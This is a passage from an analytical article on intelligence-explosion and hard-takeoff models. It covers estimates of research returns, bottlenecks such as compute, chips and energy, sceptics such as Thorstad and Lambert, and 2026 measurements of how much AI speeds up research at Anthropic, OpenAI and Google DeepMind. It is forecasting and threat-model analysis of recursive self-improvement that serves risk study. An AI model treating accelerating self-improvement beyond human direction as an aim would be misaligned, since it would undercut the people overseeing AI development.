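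Whether each doubling then takes less time than the last depends on r, which researchers can estimate from past data by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a finding that the typical family of computer algorithms became about 28 percent more efficient each year when handling large amounts of data. They estimate that research effort grew by roughly 7 percent a year, based on American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The ratio is 4, though they advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

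Most of the other estimates below come from the research group Epoch AI. The figure for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Tadepalli includes it in a comparison of published values.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
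| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and the central estimate depends on treating the number of researchers in the field as a measure of research effort.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates using their own judgement. They allow up to a doubling for improvements that developers add after the main training, and plausibly another for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they roughly halve to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the past progress with growing computing power. That growth let them run more experiments, and each new scale of model may have offered new easy discoveries.

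The final range is too wide to distinguish a hard takeoff from almost no takeoff. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes a thousand times better in a little over three months when r is 2, but in about 85 years when r is 0.5. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, but nobody can be confident either way. They add that even with an r of 0.7, the software would become about 30 times better in a bit under a year, before progress slowed further.

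Eth and Davidson also consider the objection that training takes too long. Suppose better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. Developers could use part of that gain to make training runs a third as long and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They argue that if each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training times could eventually approach zero, so training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

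Ord's theorem shows that "somewhat shorter" is not enough for an asymptote. The 6/n-month rounds get shorter every time but never produce one. Runs that each took 10 percent less time than the last would, but only if this could continue forever, which Eth and Davidson don't claim. The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the mathematical one, since both sides expect the process to meet a limit and think that progress could become dangerously fast before it does.

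### How far and how fast

An explosion ends when r falls below 1, as it must once software approaches the limit of what its chips allow. The size of the explosion depends on how far away that limit is when AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above human level, since humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science.

Nobody has measured this distance. For the companion paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) interviewed people about how much more efficient than the human brain software could become, and asked others to review the guesses. In a discussion on LessWrong, one of the two researchers accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations, and that they should have put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider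 range also puts more probability on explosions that end early.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80 percent for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. Forethought explains these figures only qualitatively, but bases the piece on then-forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The loops most likely to accelerate also seem least suited to a hard takeoff, because building factories takes longer than rewriting code.

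*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops in which improvements in one field of research help other fields and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work elsewhere leads to a vertical asymptote within six years.

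Growth towards an asymptote is concentrated at the end. In the example with an r of 2, the software improves 32-fold in the first 17 months and infinitely in the remaining three and a half months. If the real process followed such a curve for long enough, six years of growth could include several years of warning and still end in a hard takeoff. The asymptote depends on treating growth as continuous, and a minimum generation time would remove it. It also depends on fast automation, since Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

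### Why one number may not be enough

The models so far treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. With fixed chips and a fixed number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if the returns are above 1 for both. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability does, AI spreads the same computing power more thinly over a growing list of tasks.

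Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimate is the growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) divided by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments.

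The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. It happens in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of progress rates, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues, who use a different model and different data, calculate that the self-improvement loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

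When r is this close to 1, whether it is above or below makes less difference than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. In the standard equation, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of one month, a thousandfold improvement takes about eight months if r is 1.07 and about 13 months if r is 0.93. The two paths diverge completely in the long run, but they might be hard to tell apart during the first year.

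The value of r could also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, which could cause temporary growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs calculations on a chip already works at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency, AI can at most double the code's speed, and further gains have to come from other parts of AI development.

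AI might also become extremely good at finding better algorithms without improving as quickly at other tasks. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that even unlimited computing power might not produce superhuman ability at tasks without such a check. An explosion in efficiency in a mathematical model may therefore not correspond to a hard takeoff in the real world.

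Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the equation, because whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would show that progress was accelerating, but if they kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would still be no asymptote. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how close those times are to any minimum.

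## Bottlenecks that could prevent a hard takeoff

In the simplest models of self-improvement, better software alone is enough to speed up AI research. Real research also needs inputs that better software does not supply, such as chips, electricity and human judgement. Sceptics of a hard takeoff argue that at least one of these will stay scarce and limit how fast research can go.

A scarce input could keep AI progress from accelerating, delay the acceleration, or limit how capable AI eventually becomes. A limit on capability has little bearing on takeoff speed unless it is close to human level. A delay makes a hard takeoff less likely if it lengthens the rise from human-level to far superhuman AI, but not if it only postpones the start of that rise.

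### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days, but the other ten days are unchanged, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes only about nine times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The philosopher David Thorstad applies it to AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), noting that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster.

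| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does its share 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does its share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

However, the remaining share can shrink. Increasing the automated share from 90 to 99 percent raises the overall speed-up from 9-fold to 50-fold, and developers have good reason to work on the slow part because speeding up anything else by then hardly helps. But the last tasks may remain because they are the hardest to automate.

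A ninefold speed-up might also be enough for a hard takeoff, even if progress never speeds up again. If getting from human-level to far superhuman AI would take three years at the old pace, it would take about four months at nine times that pace. If it would take 30 years at the old pace, it would still take more than three. A fixed human share of the work therefore stops acceleration, but it prevents a hard takeoff only if far superhuman AI would take many years to reach at the old pace.

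Human labour should no longer be the bottleneck once AI matches people at every research task. The remaining bottlenecks would be work that faster thinking can't speed up, mainly running experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

William Hertling, a science-fiction writer, gave an early example in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014). He imagined an AI that fills 10,000 computers and wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training and two hours of checks. The tests would take 1.4 years one after another, and running them side by side would require many more computers than the AI has. But if the AI could learn just as much from copies of itself a thousandth the size, the same computers could finish all the tests in 12 hours.

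How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for it. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with butter and margarine, and complements if it can't, as with bicycle frames and wheels. More or cleverer AI researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which would make labour a substitute for computing power. If researchers must eventually test their ideas in large experiments, the two are complements.

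Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true. They use a standard measure called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In their model, research effort F depends on computing power K and labour L, with a weight γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

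Suppose research labour and chips have equal weight as inputs, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5. In the second case, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

This changes the condition for an explosion. Growth accelerates when φ + λ is above 1 if the inputs are substitutes, as in the models without computing power, but if they are complements, φ alone must be above 1. That would mean a human team of fixed size, with a fixed stock of chips, is already making faster and faster percentage gains, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the inputs are complements and φ is not above 1, a shortage of computing power would stop acceleration, however many AI researchers the software could supply.

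They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They estimated wages, staff numbers, the rental price of chips, and how much computing power each company used for research. They then checked how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power should buy a lot more of it when its relative price falls.

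In this first approach, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes. But leading models kept growing, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its latest models. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

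The two versions give different results because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as people do when they can switch to the cheaper of two goods. The other uses the price of an experiment near the scale of the latest models, which rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as people do with something they cannot do without.

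Existing data cannot show which version is right. If raw computing power were the correct measure, accounting for model size should have made no difference, yet it reversed the result. But the version that accounts for model size relies on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of large experiments, which this version is meant to measure.

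The first version is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu write that their results were qualitatively similar in every check, but when they calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side. No company in the data ever had a thousand times more researchers using the same chips, which is the situation that matters for a takeoff. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could be more informative than any number of company accounts.

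AI might also ease the computing bottleneck by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at making these predictions. *Foom & Doom 1*, a post, predicts the sudden arrival of a far more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing power. Existing chips would then be plentiful, which would remove the bottleneck, but past spending on today's kind of AI provides no evidence for or against this prediction.

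### Chips, energy and physical limits

Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book on intelligence, that overcoming a shortage of computing power depends on the whole economy. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, he writes, hardware production and energy would soon limit their progress. Thorstad writes that better hardware requires mining materials, building factories and their equipment, and generating and distributing a great deal of energy. He accepts that AI may speed up all of these, but not that it could make each thousands of times more efficient overnight.

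The effect of chip manufacture on a takeoff could depend on σ, which measures how easily AI labour can replace computing power. If AI labour can replace it, a takeoff can run on existing chips, and factories only limit how far it goes. If not, AI can improve little faster than the supply of chips grows, and a takeoff would take years because chip factories take years to build.

Energy is a weaker obstacle to a software takeoff. A data centre already running at full power can switch to better software without using more electricity, so a power shortage would delay new data centres but not improvements in existing ones. It would seriously slow a takeoff only if progress depended on adding chips.

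Physical experiments could be a similar bottleneck. Researchers running a drug trial have to wait to see whether patients recover, whereas most experiments in AI research are computations. Physical trials would still slow down work on robots and new chip-making processes. As Max More argued, they would also slow the changes a superintelligence could make in the world, but its intelligence could still rise very fast.

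The laws of physics set the firmest limits. Thorstad's example is the slowdown of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The best chips have transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Packing them more tightly takes more energy and risks overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

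Physical and computational limits would prevent a hard takeoff only if AI reached them soon after passing human level. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make this point in response to an objection from computational complexity. They define an intelligence explosion as requiring only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so the improvement need not continue forever. The human brain also runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of a data centre's power.

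### What Intel's history shows

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Ramez Naam describes corporations as superhuman intelligences that already work on making themselves smarter. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. This loop helped drive Moore's law, which Naam calls impressive enough, but it did not lead to a hard takeoff. In a 2010 version of the argument, which Vinding quotes, Naam also says that Google and Intel grew more slowly in percentage terms as they became larger.

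Naam argues that a company can feed its products back into its own work for decades without the growth rate of its collective intelligence taking off. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), a blog post that agrees with Naam, objected that Intel's collective intelligence was growing rapidly, but Naam's argument doesn't require it to have stood still.

Yudkowsky had already answered this argument in 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, after a reader of his blog raised it. He asked how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the effect would be small, with chips doubling in 17 or 19 months instead of 18, because the engineers weren't limited by their computers.

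Yudkowsky then imagined engineers who were software running on Intel's chips. With chips six doublings ahead of their time, these engineers would think, and therefore make progress, 64 times faster. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it involves faster minds but no smarter ones. It also assumes that robots and factories speed up along with the engineers. But it illustrates a feedback loop that Intel lacked. Intel's human engineers neither multiplied nor thought faster when the chips improved, while AIs doing AI research would do at least one of these whenever their software became more efficient.

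One reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on computers from 1998. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many old computers together at modest cost, but he admitted that he did not work there and could be wrong. If computers mattered more to chip design than he guessed, the feedback from better computers to better chips was stronger, and the lack of an explosion is better evidence for Naam.

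We can roughly estimate what would have happened if the number of engineers had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, using figures that Thorstad cites for the opposite purpose. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings for each doubling of research, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, it would have grown about two-millionfold, when an 18-fold increase was enough.

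Much of the extra effort consisted of factories and equipment, which do not multiply when chips improve, so this calculation does not mean that Intel's progress would have exploded. But Intel's history is only weak evidence against an explosion in software. It is better evidence that a self-improvement loop through hardware moves at the pace of its slowest parts, which would delay a takeoff that depends on new chips.

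### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad, who teaches at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person and in control of human destiny. He reports that only "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse this idea, which fits the surveys. Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, he gives three reasons to reject it.

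Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict sustained explosive growth, because an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. That model fitted past population growth, but the growth then slowed. In a blog post, Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) also puts the burden of proof on believers. It thinks machine design will very plausibly show diminishing returns, as chess programs do when they get more computing power.

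The population example is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a curve. It weakens the case for a hard takeoff less than the case for a singularity in Thorstad's sense, since a takeoff may need only a few doublings. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. Who bears the burden of proof also matters little to someone who thinks a hard takeoff has a one in ten chance and wants to prepare for it.

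Thorstad's next premise is that good ideas become harder to find as more of them are discovered. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the number of researchers looking for them matters too. The returns to research, r, account for both. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would stop acceleration if r is below 1 and only slow it down if r is above 1. Published estimates for software leave open whether r is above 1, and ideas could be getting harder to find in every field Thorstad mentions whether it is or not.

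Thorstad's remaining premise is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Research he cites found that in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, computing power rose exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

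Progress that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. Better methods can also break the pattern. Naam, too, used protein folding as an example of a problem hard enough to hold AI back, and the essayist Gwern responds by pointing to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. More importantly, a self-improvement loop can grow without making any single AI smarter, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Growth in the number of AI researchers would not necessarily slow even if Thorstad's premise is true and intelligence grows more slowly.

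Thorstad then argues that leading defences of the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers assumed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing could help invent the computer and an average person could not. Thorstad rightly replies that one comparison, from a time when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, cannot show that such gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

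Thorstad argues, most fully in a working paper (Thorstad, 2022), that Bostrom misread history. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law, with roughly constant effort. The effort was far from constant, but correcting this need not prevent an explosion. In Bostrom's version, once AI does the work, capability grows at a rate proportional to its square. With an r of 5 and no loss from duplicated work, the exponent falls from 2 to 1.8, and growth is still explosive. The assumption that intelligence keeps pace with hardware is a more serious problem, and Thorstad's figures support his criticism of it.

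### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Thorstad's evidence comes mostly from other industries. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar case from his experience building language models. Lambert agrees that AI models are becoming central to the development of their successors. But a runaway process requires that the loop needs nothing from outside, that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that none of the gain is lost. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

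Some of the friction arises because AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score does not always make a model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that automated model design caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than those earlier tools, but not to replace top researchers soon.

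Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher with three or four agents gets far more done than one without any. Some people can make use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions, so much of the extra work is repetition.

Finally, people inside companies compete for computing power. Lambert considers this friction small but permanent, because human managers decide which projects get computing power. Small automated improvements may cost less than a million dollars a day, but he doubts that any company would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing power to AI models working alone.

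A reader of Interconnects rightly asked in reply whether the friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. The limit on agents depends heavily on human supervision, and a model that could plan research well might hand out 300 tasks itself. Lambert predicts that AI managers will run into the same problem, but he gives little evidence beyond the similarity of the copies. Managers are cautious by choice, and a company might reverse that choice if it feared that a rival was pulling ahead. The gap between good scores and good judgement is harder to dismiss, because more computing power does not obviously close it.

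All three bottlenecks would delay acceleration for as long as they last, and Lambert's forecast covers only "a few years". If AI then learned to supervise itself and judge which results matter, a hard takeoff could still follow, and it would begin with more capable AI and more chips than one starting today.

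## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies can check forecasts like Lambert's against their own records, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published some of the results. Most of their figures measure how much work AI does. A few measure how fast the models improve, which matters more for a takeoff, and these show a much smaller change.

### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

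METR, the nonprofit behind the forecasting pilot of 2025, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and code records, and had interviewed about 15 key employees. The main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main finding at length.

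The public case for this estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Three unreleased models contributed to that result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 and did not include the newest models.

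METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It credits about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but calls that number very uncertain. Together, the two estimates imply that AI multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the rise, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without the extra help.

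In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). This statement and METR's could both be true, because METR compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic compared it with what its pace would be now without AI. METR still concluded that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

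Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, which was about 100 pages long, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the cuts. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

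NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Automating more of the research, however, could speed up progress further.

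METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. It also depends on their goodwill because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, a concern experts raise in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic was about to go public when the assessment came out, and investors like fast progress. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call. Anthropic therefore had two reasons to want a high number, but METR's complaint about the August report was that Anthropic's account had been too low.

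### Why the staff's own figures are so much higher

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and how the survey framed its questions.

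A 2025 METR experiment gives another reason for caution. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is more likely to have persisted, since better tools do not make people better at timing themselves.

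Even sincere reports of productivity gains can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI at everything, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour may truthfully report a twelvefold gain, even if nobody would have made the chart without AI.

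Records of how much code people write don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the increase means for research as a whole. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

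Anthropic also grades its research by how much of it AI does. In August, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26 percent of the work measured, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It had not reached full autonomy in any area. If the trend continued in a straight line, nearly all of the work could be automated by the end of 2027. But this share measures automation rather than speed, and a company that automates a quarter of its work may not finish much sooner if the slow steps are in the rest.

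### OpenAI's jagged frontier

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, estimates how often the company's agents succeed without help. Their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones.

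Part of the rise in the success rate may come from the choice of tasks. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. It will fall if researchers become more ambitious and hand over harder work. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed but does not say by how much.

"Jagged" here means that the agents' success varied by kind of work. They succeeded on 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 percent of those to launch one, and 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If a project were half monitoring and half writing such code, and people had to redo every failed assignment from scratch, the agents would save 52 percent of the human time. Writing code would take up nearly four-fifths of the remaining time, so making the agents perfect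 at monitoring would raise the saving to only about 63 percent.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. The median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at OpenAI's list prices, and $2,400 worth in October. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' working time rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per researcher per day. It also gives the figure that matters most for a takeoff, which is how fast the models are improving. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster, but the two numbers come from different versions of the index and different periods, so there could easily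 have been no real speedup.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster progress. For example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also acquired more computing power. Some of the extra experiments would therefore have happened anyway.

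OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. Someone who accepts that trade thinks 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. Asking what people would give up avoids some of the difficulties with self-reports, though the answers are still hypothetical. The result is much closer to METR's estimate than to the polls at Anthropic.

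People also still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some of those who worked on the main phase of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

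OpenAI sells Codex, so a report on how much its own researchers value it is also advertising. That makes the less flattering numbers, such as the 25 percent and the nearly unchanged index, more believable than the spending figures.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remark

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of its research, and rated the risk from such acceleration as low for now. The article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises the evidence, which included a survey of only 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. Agents handled 11.9 percent of changes entirely in September, up from 7.5 percent in April.

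DeepMind also tracks an index based on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is 30 percent faster, but the difference is not statistically significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. The data are too noisy to confirm or rule out a 30 percent speed-up, which is the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The newest model in the report, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

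Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports the remark but gives no measurement to support it. Neon, the newest of the models he was praising, came out in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, so the pace may have changed after the October report. Or he may have meant only that AI does a lot of the work, which the report had already said.

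The two statements served different purposes. A company that finds a low risk in a safety report has fewer precautions to justify. Its chief has reason to tell a financial newspaper that the technology is speeding up while the parent company is spending about $205 billion in a year. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contains numbers and the interview does not.

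| Company | A measure of AI use | Recent progress compared with the earlier pace | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff say AI makes them 12 times as productive | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time rose 11-fold | About 1.2 times, from two versions of an index | OpenAI and Epoch AI |
| Google DeepMind | AI writes over 75% of production code | 1.3 times, not statistically significant | Google DeepMind |

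The indexes differ, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than its rivals, or it may have had a slower start. At all three companies, AI does far more work than it did a year ago, but the models improve at most two or three times as fast. Much of the extra work must be going into tasks that add little to the next model, into checking and repairing what agents produce, or into keeping up a pace that would otherwise have fallen.

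### Research without an answer key

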